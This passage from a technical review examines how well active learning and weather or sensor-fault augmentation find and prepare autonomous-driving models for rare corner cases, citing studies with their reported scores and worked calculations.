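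The tests can't settle this, because they used small photographs with one subject each. Schmidt and colleagues hid some classes of three standard image collections and mixed in random noise, handwritten digits or pictures from other collections as irrelevant data. Joda found the hidden classes fastest in every setting, and in most of them nearly everything it selected was relevant. But handwritten digits are much easier to tell from photographs of animals than a farm track is from a country road. A street image can also contain both a carriage and a farm track, and a filter that accepts or rejects whole images must either discard the carriage or keep the farm track. Schmidt and colleagues leave object detection and pixel labelling to future work.

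## When does active learning beat random labelling, and when does it fail?

Random choice needs no model and almost no compute, so a selection method is only worth using if it produces a better detector for the same labelling cost. Developers looking for corner cases also need a separate score for the rare cases, which most driving studies don't report. Waymo's rare-example mining experiment did, and its AP on long vehicles was about 13 points higher than with random choice.

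### NVIDIA's bicycles

In *Scalable Active Learning for Object Detection*, Haussmann, Fenzi and colleagues (2020) compared active learning with random labelling on an unusually large scale, using NVIDIA's 847,000 labelled road images with five classes of object. They trained six detectors on a random 100,000 of these images, then added 200,000 in each of three rounds. They chose the new images at random for one training set and by mutual information, the measure of disagreement that BALD uses, for the other. The scores are AP averaged over object sizes.

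| Training images | Bicycles: selected / random | Cars: selected / random | All classes: selected / random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300,000 | about 62% / 54.4% | 91.9% / 91.9% | 70.9% / 67.7% |
| 500,000 | 61.0% / 56.8% | 91.8% / 92.2% | 70.5% / 68.5% |
| 700,000 | 58.0% / 56.5% | 91.8% / 92.3% | 69.5% / 69.2% |
| All images | 55.6% | 92.3% | 69.0% |

Selection helped most with bicycles. Its overall lead over random labelling shrank from 3.2 points to 0.3 as the two training sets came to share most of their images. Training on everything gave a worse bicycle score than training on 300,000 selected images, so part of the gain probably comes from the mix, which devotes more of the training to difficult objects. When Haussmann and colleagues let the algorithm pick already labelled images again, the bicycle score reached 65.3% with only 402,000 distinct images. A developer might get some of this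 effect by oversampling bicycles in a random set, but the study didn't test this.

Labelling costs also differed between sets with the same number of images. In a separate one-round test, the random images contained 3.70 million boxes, while those with the highest mutual information contained 4.77 million. The most accurate method, which summed the entropy of all detections, selected images containing 7.11 million.

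NVIDIA's best-known result comes from a different experiment, on pedestrians and cyclists at night. Eight detectors scored 2 million unlabelled night images, and the algorithm picked 19,000. Experts picked another 19,000 by hand. Haussmann and colleagues held back a tenth of each set for testing, trained on the rest together with the existing data, and repeated this three times.

| Gain over the existing model, in points | Manual choice | Active learning |
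|---|---|---|
| Bicycles, all new test images | 1.36 | 5.94 |
| Persons, all new test images | 0.74 | 3.28 |
| Bicycles, manually chosen test images | 2.28 | 3.18 |
| Persons, manually chosen test images | 1.28 | 1.35 |

Shapiro's post on NVIDIA's blog, *What Is Active Learning?*, put the gain from active learning at 3 times the gain from manual selection for pedestrians and 4.4 times for bicycles. (The pedestrian figure matches the paper's text, which puts the manual gain at 1.1 points instead of 0.74.) Half of the test images were selected by the algorithm, which favours the detector trained on similar images. On the manually selected test images, the ratio falls to 1.4 for bicycles, and the advantage for pedestrians almost disappears. That test may favour manual selection, since the experts often picked runs of neighbouring video frames, and some neighbours may have been split between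 the training and test sets. The labelling costs were within 5% of each other, and the two classes of interest were scored separately. But the experiment had no random baseline, so it doesn't show that active learning beats random selection at night.

### Two studies of planned paths

More recent comparisons concern end-to-end driving, in which one network turns sensor data into a planned path. They score the path instead of the detections.

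Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Active Learning from Scene Embeddings for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, tested a method called SEAD by using it to select 30% of the 700 nuScenes training scenes in three equal batches. For the first batch, SEAD sorts the scenes into 12 groups by daylight, rain, and how much the car accelerated and turned, then draws from each group in proportion to its size. For later batches, it picks the scenes in which the network's representation of the map and other road users changes most between frames.

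With the full labelling budget, active selection gave planned paths that were on average 0.61 m from the human driver's and a collision rate of 0.21%. Random choice gave 0.78 m and 0.37%, and training on all the data gave 0.70 m and 0.25%. Grouping the scenes without the later selection steps gave 0.67 m and 0.23%, so most of the gain over random choice came from spreading the labels over light, weather and manoeuvres, which needs no uncertainty score.

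The random baseline is weak evidence, because its results come from an earlier paper and have no error bars. SEAD's results are split by driving conditions but not by rare object. At night, SEAD with a 30% budget had a collision rate of 0.30%, compared with 1.25% for random choice, but training on all the data did better, at 0.14%.

Dimlioglu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling-Aware Data Selection for End-to-End Autonomous Driving Systems*, estimate how quickly each kind of data stops helping. Their method, MOSAIC, groups recordings by city and fits a curve to a few small training runs for each one:

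gain(n) = a · (1 − e^(−n/τ)).

Here n is the number of clips added from a city, a is the most they can improve the score, and a larger τ means slower improvement. MOSAIC adds one clip at a time from the city with the largest expected gain. Suppose city A has a = 5 points and τ = 500, and city B has a = 8 points and τ = 4,000. The first clip from city A would add about 0.01 points and the first from city B about 0.002, so MOSAIC takes about 800 clips from city A before adding any from city B.

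The test used ten-second clips from two collections. For OpenScene, the planner started with 1,000 clips, and the pool for selection held 31,539. For Navtrain, whose creators had already picked out demanding scenes, it started with 460, and the pool held 4,141. The scores combine nine measures of rule-following and comfort, and 100 is perfect.

| Clips added | Random | Uncertainty | Core-set | MOSAIC |
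|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenScene, 250 | 72.84 | 70.78 | 76.26 | 77.38 |
| OpenScene, 1,000 | 75.84 | 71.12 | 80.46 | 81.68 |
| OpenScene, 4,000 | 80.38 | 73.46 | 83.63 | 84.25 |
| Navtrain, 1,600 | 88.62 | 87.75 | 89.30 | 90.18 |

MOSAIC matched the score of 4,000 random OpenScene clips with 18% as many clips. On Navtrain, it matched the score of 1,600 random clips with 37% as many. Random selection does worse when much of the pool is uneventful driving, so the saving on one pool is a poor predictor of the saving on another. Core-set selection achieved most of MOSAIC's gain on OpenScene without the extra training runs that MOSAIC requires.

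Dimlioglu and colleagues averaged two or three runs per result, and most of the differences are larger than the variation between runs. They didn't score rare objects separately. MOSAIC ranks the clips within each city by how badly the current planner does on them. Checking a plan for collisions seems to require knowing where the other road users are, so MOSAIC may reduce training time more than labelling work.

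### Why reported savings shrink

Most research on active learning uses everyday photographs, and several studies found that the reported benefits depend on how the networks were trained. In *Parting with Illusions about Deep Active Learning*, Mittal, Tatarchenko and colleagues (2019) used CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes. Without augmentation, the best selection method beat random choice by 3.2 points. With modern augmentation, every method improved a great deal and all finished within 0.4 points of one another.

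Mittal and colleagues also let the network learn from the unlabelled images, which any developer running active learning already has. With 5,000 randomly chosen images labelled, it nearly matched the selection methods' results with 20,000. The results were similar for pixel labelling, where they measured labelling effort in mouse clicks. Entropy selection beat random choice by about 1.1 points of mIoU, but once the network also learned from unlabelled images, no selection method beat random choice.

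Munjal, Hayat and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust and Reproducible Active Learning Using Neural Networks*, found two earlier papers whose random baselines differed by 13 points under the same settings. A new method can look good because the baseline is poor. They trained each method 25 times, with five different starting sets, and accuracy had a standard deviation of 1 to 2.5 points. No method differed significantly from random choice. Better regularisation improved accuracy more than any of them. With it, training on a random 20% of CIFAR-10 gave 86.2% accuracy, compared with 82.6% from a random 40% without it.

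In *Navigating the Pitfalls of Active Learning Evaluation* (2023), Lüth, Bungert and colleagues tuned the learning rate and two other settings before comparing methods. With 200 labels, their networks were as accurate as an earlier study's were with 1,000. The tuning needed labels too, since their validation set held five times as many as the first training set. They also point out that to find the best selection method for a new dataset, a developer would have to label a separate set of samples for each method, which would undo the savings in labelling. Developers therefore have to choose a method based on tests with other data. On MIO-TCD, a collection of traffic-camera images, two methods did worse than random choice, which developers could not have predicted from the tests on other datasets. *nnActive* (2025) lists similar problems in research on 3D medical scans, including tests in too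 few settings.

These studies are weaker evidence against active learning for corner cases than they first appear. CIFAR-10 has the same number of images in each class, so a random sample already covers every class. Lüth and colleagues found larger gains from active learning when class sizes were unequal. Munjal and colleagues found no such benefit, but in their test the most common class was only about five times as frequent as the rarest. Lüth and colleagues used a ratio of 50 to 1 in one dataset, and ratios in driving data can be far higher.

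Average scores can hide or exaggerate the benefit of active learning for rare classes. With ten equally weighted classes, raising the AP of one rare class from 10% to 30% adds 2 points to the mean. So does raising every class by 2 points, which helps the rare class much less.

Pretraining also narrows the gap between active learning and random labelling. In experiments by Lüth and colleagues, networks pretrained on unlabelled images performed better overall and gained less from active learning. Pretraining doesn't always close the gap, though. In MOSAIC's tests, a gap remained even though the planner started from a pretrained image network.

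### Too few labels to choose by

Uncertainty scores are poor guides when the model has seen very few labels, which researchers call the cold-start problem. Hacohen, Dekel and Weinshall (2022), in *Active Learning on a Budget*, argue that small budgets call for typical examples and large ones for unusual examples. In their simplest calculation, 80% of the data is easy and 20% is hard, and a hard sample teaches the model a tenth as much about its own region as an easy sample does. If the error falls exponentially and the labels are random, the average error after m units of labelling is

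error(m) = 0.8 · e^(−0.8m) + 0.2 · e^(−0.02m).

Extra labelling lowers the error at a rate of 0.8 · e^(−0.8m) in the easy region and 0.02 · e^(−0.02m) in the hard region. At the start, the rate is 40 times as high in the easy region. The two rates are equal at about m = 4.7, and by m = 10 the rate is about 60 times as high in the hard region.

Their method for small budgets, TypiClust, groups images by their embeddings and labels one from the densest part of each group. With ten labels chosen this way, a network that also learned from the unlabelled images classified 93.2% of CIFAR-10 correctly, about 39 points more than with ten random labels. The calculation minimises average error. In this model, where labels from one region don't help with the other, a developer who cared only about the hard region would label hard samples from the start. But a real detector needs ordinary examples to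 learn what wheels and legs look like.

The calculation doesn't give the number of images at which a real project should switch strategies. *How to Select Which Active Learning Strategy is Best Suited* (2023) proposes using the data at hand to test whether a strategy for small or large labelling budgets fits better.

Pretrained vision models can help choose the first batch because they supply embeddings before any labelling. *Enhancing Active Learning Performance with Initial Data Selection Based on Foundation Models* (Mirzaee, Fallah Estalkhzir and Mohammadi, 2026) used one such model, YOLO-World, to pick 50 varied aerial photographs. A detector trained on them reached an AP of 43.8%, compared with 37.2% from 50 random ones. The same uncertainty-based method then added ten images per round to each set. After four more rounds the scores were 56.9% and 56.4%, a difference far smaller than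 the variation between runs, so the better start helped early on but hardly affected the final result. YOLO-World also received the class names as text, so the test doesn't show whether it would find objects nobody had named.

### Samples the model can't learn

Selection can still fail with a larger initial labelled set, because the most uncertain samples may be impossible to learn. *Mind Your Outliers!* (Karamcheti, Krishna et al., 2021) tested eight selection methods on models that answer questions about photographs. None of the methods consistently beat random choice across five models and four datasets, even when half the pool already had labels.

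Karamcheti and colleagues traced the failure to what they call collective outliers, groups of similar examples that these models can't learn. Some questions required reading a word on a car, for example, and others required knowledge that wasn't in the picture. To find these outliers, they recorded the model's confidence in the correct answer throughout training, which stays low for collective outliers but rises or at least fluctuates for learnable examples. The selection methods tended to select the outliers, and removing them from the pool made active learning more efficient.

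In driving, the equivalent would be the distant cars with a dozen lidar points. Uncertainty selection also did badly in MOSAIC's OpenScene test, where training on 4,000 clips chosen for uncertainty gave a lower score than training on 1,000 random ones. Dimlioglu and colleagues measured uncertainty by how evenly the planner spread its preference over thousands of candidate paths. That measure may be high wherever several paths are equally good, and more labels wouldn't change it.

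The confidence test needs the correct labels, so it can't screen frames that nobody has labelled. A developer could still run it after each round and stop buying labels for groups of frames on which the model isn't improving. This risks stopping too early on rare objects, because an object with only two or three examples looks the same as an unlearnable one until the model has seen more examples.

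### A training set that no longer matches the road

Mittal and colleagues suspected that selection also does harm by distorting the training set. *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* (2021) examines this distortion, which makes the average loss on the labelled samples a biased estimate of the loss on the road.

The basic correction gives each sample a weight that is inversely proportional to its chance of selection. If sample i had a probability qᵢ of being drawn from a pool of N, its weight is

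wᵢ = 1 / (N · qᵢ).

Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 frames show a cyclist at night, and the algorithm is 20 times as likely to draw each of these frames as each other frame. In a batch of 1,000, about 168 frames then show a cyclist at night, compared with 10 in a random batch. Correcting for the uneven sampling gives each of the 168 a weight of about 0.06 and each other frame a weight of 1.19. The cyclist frames then have a total weight of 10, the same as in a random batch, so the developer pays to label 168 rare frames that count only as much as 10 in training. Drawing many frames without replacement requires a further adjustment to the weights.

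The correction also works only if the algorithm draws frames at random with known probabilities. Most methods take the top of a ranking, which gives every other frame a probability of zero, and no weight can make up for frames that could not be selected. A frame drawn at a hundredth of the average rate gets a weight of 100, so one wrong label on it can have a large effect.

*On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* found that leaving the bias from non-random selection uncorrected can hurt simple models such as linear regression but can help neural networks generalise. *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022) adds that correcting this bias leaves a separate one, which arises because the network computes its loss on the same samples it has fitted. In NVIDIA's three-round test, the selection bias seems to have done little harm. Cars scored up to half a point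 lower with selected images than with random ones, while bicycles scored between 1.5 and nearly 8 points higher. A developer aiming at rare cases therefore has little reason to correct the bias by reweighting the training loss.

### Testing on twenty examples

The distortion matters more when a developer wants to know how good the detector is. Kottke, Schellinger and colleagues (2019), in *Limitations of Assessing Active Learning Performance at Runtime*, reviewed ways of estimating a classifier's performance from actively chosen labels and found none reliable. An ordinary test set may not help either. After NVIDIA's night-time training, the detector's performance hardly changed on the original 33,000 test images, although it did change on the new night images.

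The developer therefore needs to test on samples of the rare case that weren't used for training, because the network may have memorised the ones it was trained on. Holding samples back for testing leaves fewer for training.

Suppose a fleet has recorded 20 separate encounters with horse-drawn carriages. The table shows the exact 95% confidence intervals for recall that the developer can calculate from these encounters.

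| Held back | Left for training | Found in the test | Measured recall | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15 | 4 | 80% | 28% to 99% |
| 5 | 15 | 5 | 100% | 48% to 100% |
| 10 | 10 | 8 | 80% | 44% to 97% |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 100% | 69% to 100% |

If the detector finds all n carriages, the lower limit is the recall r for which rⁿ = 0.025. With five carriages, that is 0.48. A detector that misses half of all carriages would still find all five about 3% of the time. For the lower limit to exceed 0.9, the detector would have to find 36 out of 36 carriages, which is more than the fleet has recorded.

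Showing that retraining helped is also difficult. If the old detector missed five carriages and the new one finds them all without missing any that the old one found, a two-sided sign test gives a p-value of 2 × (1/2)⁵, or about 0.06. Reaching the usual threshold of 0.05 takes six such improvements, so no result on a test set of five carriages could reach it.

The intervals assume that the encounters are independent. Twenty frames of one carriage count as one encounter, and all of them belong on the same side of the split. The test carriages should also be a random draw from the 20. If the developer tests on the carriages the old detector missed, the detector will look worse than it is. Even with a random draw, it can look too good if the fleet's search missed the carriages that are hardest to recognise.

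Cross-validation uses the examples more fully. The developer trains four detectors, each on 15 of the carriages, and tests each on the other five, so every carriage is used for testing once. If the detectors find 16 of the 20, treating the results as one test gives an interval of 56% to 94% for the detection rate. Cross-validation takes four full training runs, and its estimate describes detectors trained on 15 carriages, not the final one trained on all 20.

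## How does augmentation prepare a model for weather and sensor faults?

Horse-drawn carriages are hard to collect because a fleet has to encounter each one. Software can add fog to recordings that people have already labelled, because developers know to expect fog and physics describes its effect on a camera or lidar. The same is true of other covariate corner cases that developers can name in advance. Routine augmentation isn't enough for these cases because, as *AtteConDA* (2026) points out, mirroring or rotating images produces more training samples but doesn't change the weather or the time of day.

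### Drawing fog into a photograph

Fog droplets scatter light. If each metre of fog removes a small share β of the light coming from an object, the share left after d metres is

t = exp(−βd).

The droplets also scatter daylight towards the camera, which gives fog its own pale colour, the airlight L. A thin layer of fog at distance s, with thickness ds, adds β · L · ds, and the fog in front of that layer lets through exp(−βs) of it. Adding up all the layers between the camera and the object gives L · (1 − exp(−βd)), so the camera records

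observed colour = scene colour × t + airlight × (1 − t).

If β is 0.02 per metre, visibility (the distance at which t falls to 5%) is 2.996 / β, or about 150 m. Suppose a dark car has a brightness of 40 (out of 255), the road right behind it 120, and the airlight 200.

| Distance | t | Car | Road | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fog | 100% | 40 | 120 | 80 |
| 50 m | 37% | 141 | 171 | 29 |
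| 100 m | 14% | 178 | 189 | 11 |
| 150 m | 5% | 192 | 196 | 4 |

The airlight is the same for both, so it cancels out of the difference and the contrast is multiplied by t. The labels don't change, so a car 200 m away would keep its label with less than 2% of its contrast left, and training would penalise the network for missing a car that nobody could see.

Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool used this model to make Foggy Cityscapes (*Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data*, 2017), which has five fog densities from β = 0.005 (600 m visibility) to 0.06 (50 m). The model assumes that fog is evenly spread and airlight is constant, which generally holds only in daytime.

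The formula needs the distance of every pixel. Cityscapes has two cameras side by side, and an object's position shifts between the two images by an amount called the disparity. The depth is

depth = f · b / disparity,

where f is the focal length in pixels and b the distance between the cameras. If f · b is 500, an object 100 m away shifts by 5 pixels, and an error of one pixel puts it at 83 m or 125 m. Its remaining contrast in the artificial fog is then 19% or 8% instead of 14%.

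Holes in the depth map can cause more serious errors. The matching software finds no depth for many pixels, and a simple repair copies the value of the nearest pixel that has one. If a pole 20 m away gets the depth of a house 100 m away, the simulated fog leaves it 14% of its contrast instead of 67%, so the pole nearly vanishes while its label remains. Sakaridis and colleagues instead divided each image into about 2,000 small patches of similar colour. They fitted a plane to every patch with enough depth values and gave each remaining patch the plane of a nearby patch of similar colour. A final filter aligned the fog with the edges in the photograph.

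They also discarded most of the finely labelled images. They kept only overcast scenes, because sharp shadows look wrong in fog, and only those in which the software had taken the airlight from a patch of sky. This left 550 images, 498 of them for training.

Sakaridis and colleagues took a segmentation network trained on clear Cityscapes images and trained it further on the 498 foggy ones. On 101 photographs of real foggy streets, its mIoU rose from 34.9% to 37.8%. With the simple depth repair, it reached only 36.2%, so poor depth removed more than half of the gain. Thicker fog also gave a smaller gain, with an mIoU of 36.1% at β = 0.02 compared with 37.8% at β = 0.01. The training schedule mattered as much as the fog. These results used a declining learning rate, and with a constant rate even the best simulation gave 34.4%, slightly below the starting point.

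A computer-generated scene avoids the depth problem because the renderer computes every distance. Hahner, Dai and colleagues added fog to 25,000 such scenes in *Semantic Understanding of Foggy Scenes with Purely Synthetic Data* (2019) and outperformed earlier methods on real fog. Combining these scenes with the earlier data improved the results further.

### Weakened and false lidar returns

A laser pulse crosses the fog twice, so the object's return is multiplied by t², or exp(−2βd). With β = 0.02, 14% of the return remains at 50 m and 2% at 100 m. The fog also reflects part of the pulse, mostly from close to the sensor, and the lidar may report that reflection as an object.

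*Fog Simulation on Real LiDAR Point Clouds for 3D Object Detection* (Hahner, Sakaridis and colleagues, 2021) calculates two returns for every point in a clear-weather recording, one from the object and one from the simulated fog. If the object's return is stronger, the point stays in place with a lower intensity. If the fog's return is stronger, the simulation moves the point to the distance of the fog and adds random scatter. This reproduces a pattern in real fog recordings, where false points appear in front of open space but rarely in front of a nearby hillside, because the hillside sends back a stronger return than the fog.

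In one study, researchers added simulated fog of random density to 3,469 clear scenes, trained five detectors on them, and tested the detectors on 786 scenes recorded in real dense fog. Average precision for cars was 1.0 to 4.6 points higher than with training on the clear scenes alone. Pedestrian detection improved in three of the detectors and got worse in the other two.

What a lidar measures in fog depends on droplet size as well as visibility. *Effect of Fog Particle Size Distribution on 3D Object Detection* (2024) calculated the lidar returns from droplet sizes, which changed the simulated point clouds and the detection scores, most clearly in dense fog.

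Snow requires a different calculation because a single flake can block a large part of one beam and miss the next. *LiDAR Snowfall Simulation for Robust 3D Object Detection* (Hahner, Sakaridis and colleagues, 2022) scatters virtual flakes around the sensor and calculates the share of each beam that each flake intercepts. The strength of an echo is proportional to that share and falls with the square of the distance. Suppose a flake 5 m away covers 5% of a beam, and the rest hits a car 50 m away that reflects light equally well. The ratio of the echoes is 0.05 / 5² to 0.95 / 50², so the flake's echo is about five times as strong, and the lidar records the flake instead of the point on the car.

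The method also simulates wet roads. A thin film of water reflects the pulse away from the sensor like a mirror, and the simulation deletes any road point whose return falls below the sensor's noise level. In the real recordings, wet ground was the main cause of missing road points.

Hahner and colleagues added simulated snow to every tenth training sample. On 1,404 frames of real heavy snowfall, average precision for cars rose in all seven detectors, by 0.5 to 2.1 points. The best detector went from 39.7% to 41.8%, and its score in clear weather hardly changed. Adding wet ground as well as snow improved on snow alone in only three of the seven detectors.

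*WILD SAM* (Khatounabadi, Lu and Radha, 2026), a more recent test, found a larger gain. It used a simulator called LISA, which deletes a lidar point if a snowflake or raindrop would have sent back the stronger return and otherwise only weakens it. No object moves, so the original boxes still fit. A detector trained on summer recordings had a mean AP of 24.3% in real snow, and training with simulated snow raised it to 32.0%. AP rose by 14.5 points for pedestrians and 2.9 for cars. Car AP was still only 23.9% in snow, compared with 69.0% in summer. In rain, training with the same simulator lowered the mean AP of a different detector by 1.2 points. *Simulating Realistic LiDAR Data Under Adverse Weather for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) attributes such limits to physical models that oversimplify real weather, and proposes combining physics with a network that learns from data.

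### Rain and wet roads

Rain adds streaks to the image, darkens the sky, wets the lens and makes the road reflective. *A-BDD* (Assion, Gressner and colleagues, 2024) simulates these effects separately. It builds on BDD100K, whose pixel-labelled part has fewer than 100 rainy images, and includes 35 versions of each of 1,820 fair-weather daytime images. The versions cover seven types of change, such as rain streaks, puddles, dense fog and sun glare, at five strengths each.

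They then took a segmentation network trained on BDD100K and fine-tuned a separate copy on each version. They tested the copies on real rain images from ACDC, a collection of about 4,000 labelled images of fog, rain, snow and night. The original network had an mIoU of 50.7%. Rain streaks worked best, raising mIoU to between 51.4% and 52.1%, depending on their strength. The strongest mixture of all the rain effects lowered it to 48.4%.

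These gains are probably overstated, because Assion and colleagues saved the network at 30 points during training and picked the version that did best on the test images. Images with artificial sun glare also raised the score on real rain, to as much as 51.3%, so part of the improvement seems to come from the additional training rather than the artificial rain. They could have measured that part by training on the same 1,820 images without any effects.

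Tijink, Tolstobrov and colleagues (2026), in *Rain Beyond Streaks*, put more work into the road surface. Existing networks estimate the depth of each pixel and mark the ground, and their method then adds rain in four steps:

1. It mirrors the upper part of the image at the top edge of the ground, blurs the mirror image and blends it into the road and pavement.
2. It draws puddles with irregular random outlines, distorted reflections and ripples.
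3. It adds fog, using the same kind of formula as above.
4. It draws the rain in ten layers by distance, with long, bright streaks close to the camera and faint ones further away.

When the effects were added one at a time, reflections hurt existing segmentation networks most. In a survey, 77 people ranked the images as more realistic than those from three earlier methods.

Tijink and colleagues then trained two segmentation networks, GCNet and SegFormer, on Cityscapes with 9% of the images made rainy, and tested them on real rain. They measured mIoU, which counts all 19 classes equally, and frequency-weighted IoU, which weights each class by its number of pixels, so the road counts for far more than bicycles. GCNet improved on both measures. SegFormer's mIoU stayed at about 42.6%, but its frequency-weighted IoU rose from 78.2% to 80.6%.

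In a run with 30% rainy images, SegFormer's IoU rose by 10.5 points for road and 13.0 for pavement, and GCNet's rose by 19.4 and 23.4. A plausible reason is that puddles are still labelled "road" when they reflect a building, so the network learns to ignore the reflection. In SegFormer, the two gains together add only about 1.2 points to the mIoU, and losses in other classes can cancel that out. Scores fell mainly for rare classes such as buses and bicycles, which is a poor result for developers who care about those classes.

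Object detection showed no consistent gain. Tijink and colleagues point out that their detector detects eight classes of people and vehicles, which don't include the road and the pavement, where segmentation gained most. Rain does make detection worse, so there was room for improvement, and they suggest that heavier simulated rain might be needed. The detector also used a much larger pretrained network than the segmentation models, which may have left less room for the artificial rain to improve it, so the two experiments differed in more than the task.

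### Noise, dead pixels and missing cameras

Sensor faults are simpler to imitate than weather because many of them only require deleting or overwriting data. For electronic noise, the software adds a random number to each pixel value. For a dead pixel, it sets one position to black or white, and for a video model it must use the same position in every frame. It imitates mud or a water drop with an opaque or blurred patch. A-BDD includes drops on the lens in some of its wet-street and rain images.

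A lidar scans the scene in horizontal layers, and a failed beam removes one layer. If the layers are 0.4 degrees apart, about six of them hit a person 40 m away. If every second beam fails, the detector has to recognise the person from three layers. Training on recordings with random layers removed prepares the detector for this.

To simulate a missing camera, the software replaces its whole image with zeros. If a vehicle has six cameras and the software blanks one at random in 10% of training samples, each camera is missing in about 1.7% of them. The model can then learn to use the lidar or a neighbouring camera when a camera fails.

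Labels need more care when a camera is blanked than when light fog is added. If another sensor still covers the object, the label should stay, because the model should learn to find the object with the remaining sensors. If only the blanked camera could see the object, keeping the label trains the model to guess. A developer can remove such labels and have the vehicle report the fault and slow down instead.

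### Turning clear scenes into bad weather with generative models

Hand-written rules work less well for conditions that change the whole scene, such as night or settled snow. Darkening a daytime photograph, for example, doesn't produce the lit headlamps or the dark areas between street lights that a night image needs. Generative models learn such changes from examples. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), one network alters the image while another is trained to distinguish the results from real images of the target condition, and each improves by competing with the other. On its own, this training doesn't prevent the first network from erasing a cyclist, which would make the label wrong.

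Training on matched pairs, with the same scene in clear and in bad weather, would solve much of this problem, but traffic never repeats itself exactly. Shapiro, Showgan and Mullick (2025), in *Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions*, working at Bosch, therefore used the driving simulator CARLA to replay the same drive in different weather. A diffusion model then made the simulated images look more realistic. Because diffusion models tend to distort small objects, the method blends the two versions,

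blended image = w × diffusion image + (1 − w) × simulator image,

with a weight w for each class. It is 0.9 for buildings and sky, 0.3 for pedestrians and 0.1 for cars and traffic lights, so a car comes almost entirely from the simulator, which knows where it is. The method also matches the colours to real photographs, using 20 unlabelled ones for each condition.

A GAN trained on these pairs turned real, labelled, clear images from ACDC into fog, rain, snow and night scenes. A segmentation network then trained on the clear images, the GAN's images and images altered with simple filters. The table gives the mIoU on ACDC's validation images for this network and three others, including one trained on real images of bad weather.

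| Test images | Clear images only | Plus simple filters | Plus generated set | Plus real bad weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 83.48% | 83.32% | 83.35% | 85.53% |
| Rain | 78.65% | 79.51% | 78.98% | 82.35% |
| Night | 57.81% | 60.61% | 60.48% | 62.12% |
| Snow | 76.97% | 77.79% | 77.85% | 82.54% |
| Clear | 78.57% | 78.20% | 81.72% | 78.82% |
| All | 75.09% | 75.86% | 76.48% | 78.27% |

Shapiro and colleagues report that their method closed 42% of the gap between training on clear images only and training with real bad-weather images (the figures in the last row give 44%). Much of that gain comes from clear scenes, and on the adverse images alone the mIoU rose only from 75.1% to 75.5%. The method closed 62% of the gap at night, 16% in snow and 9% in rain, and in fog the score fell slightly. Simple filters did about as well in all four conditions. The night filter, for example, darkens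 an image by raising each pixel's brightness, on a scale from 0 to 1, to the power of 2.3, which lowers a brightness of 0.5 to about 0.2.

On ACDC's separate test images of bad weather, the network scored 78.57%, compared with a published score of 77.6% for the model it builds on. The best competitor scored 78.8% after training on unlabelled real images of bad weather. The artificial weather may not account for all of the network's gain of about one point over the model it builds on, because the network also trained on ACDC's clear images, while earlier versions of such models usually trained on Cityscapes only.

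More recent methods try to preserve the labels in other ways. *AutoWeather4D* (2026) describes a way to edit video using an explicit model of the scene's geometry, so the original pixel labels still apply. A segmentation network trained on the edited frames performed better in real bad weather, but the test was meant to check the geometry, not to achieve the best published result. *FrozenDrive* (2026) describes a diffusion model that adds night or rain from a text prompt and keeps the existing annotations. A driving model trained on its images did better at detection, mapping and planning at night than models trained with rule-based filters or two other generators.

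Generators also need examples of bad weather, which are scarce. *AutoAWG* (2026) trains its video generator partly on still images from ACDC. It takes smaller and smaller crops of each image, centred on the road's vanishing point, and enlarges them to the same size. A sequence of 45 such frames looks like driving forward, although the other cars never move.

### How researchers score realism

In *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images*, Ruck, Vautravers and colleagues (2026) used two libraries of rule-based filters and four generative models to add fog, rain, snow or night to 40 clear ACDC images. Three vision-language models each compared the results with the originals and accepted an image only if the new condition looked convincing and the rest of the scene was unchanged.

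| Images | Accepted, all conditions | Accepted, fog only |
|---|---|---|
| Best generative model (Qwen) | 94.8% | 97.5% |
| Best rule-based library overall (imgaug) | 26.3% | 61.7% |

The filters came closest in fog, which mostly lowers contrast. Nearly all the rejected imgaug images kept their content but looked artificial, while two thirds of Qwen's rejected images looked real but changed the scene. Changing the scene is worse for training data, because moving or deleting an object makes its label wrong, and a person looking only at the image may not notice.

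The jury accepted only 91.7% of real snow images and 93.3% of real rain images, perhaps because light snow or rain is hard to see. An artificial image of a blizzard can therefore score higher than a real image of snow. One judge was much stricter than the others with artificial images. Ruck and colleagues didn't check the verdicts against human ratings, and they recommend using the scores only to rank methods.

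They also measured how close the altered images came to real ones in an embedding. For a condition k, the score is

d_rel = d_k − d_0,

where d_k is the distance to the distribution of real images of that condition and d_0 is the distance to real bad-weather images in general. The subtraction removes what all street scenes have in common. The generative models again did much better than the filters, but OpenAI's model, third in the jury's ranking, came first.

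Neither score measures whether the images improve a detector. At night, the jury rejected more than 80% of the images from both filter libraries, yet in the Bosch test simple filters raised the night score as much as the generated set did. Assion and colleagues compared a realism score with training results. They used the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the average and spread of the embeddings in two sets of images. Across their 35 sets, those closer to real rain tended to give a higher mIoU after training, with a correlation of −0.77 between FID and mIoU. However, puddles hardly helped, even though their FIDs (118 to 128) were about the same as those of rain streaks (121 to 128). The sets furthest from real rain, such as the densest fog and the strongest rain mixture, did worst, so the FID seems more useful for discarding bad simulations than for choosing among reasonable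 ones.

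## Where does augmentation stop helping?

Augmentation prepares a model for the image damage its developers simulated. Real weather may be heavier than the simulation or of a different kind, and it may hide an object completely.

### From one kind of damage to another

In 2018, Geirhos and colleagues trained image classifiers on distorted photographs. The networks outperformed people on distortions seen in training but did very badly on others. Training on salt-and-pepper noise did not help with uniform white noise. In 2021, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie found that accuracy depended strongly on how similar the augmentations were to the corruptions in the tests. Recent augmentation methods did markedly worse on corruptions chosen to be unlike those in the standard benchmark.

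Two versions of the same effect can also differ too much for training on one to prepare a network for the other. Kar, Yeo and colleagues (2022), in *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation*, point out that simple simulated motion blur smears the whole image equally, whereas a moving camera blurs near objects more than distant ones. They report that networks trained with existing augmentations lost a lot of accuracy on versions that account for distance.

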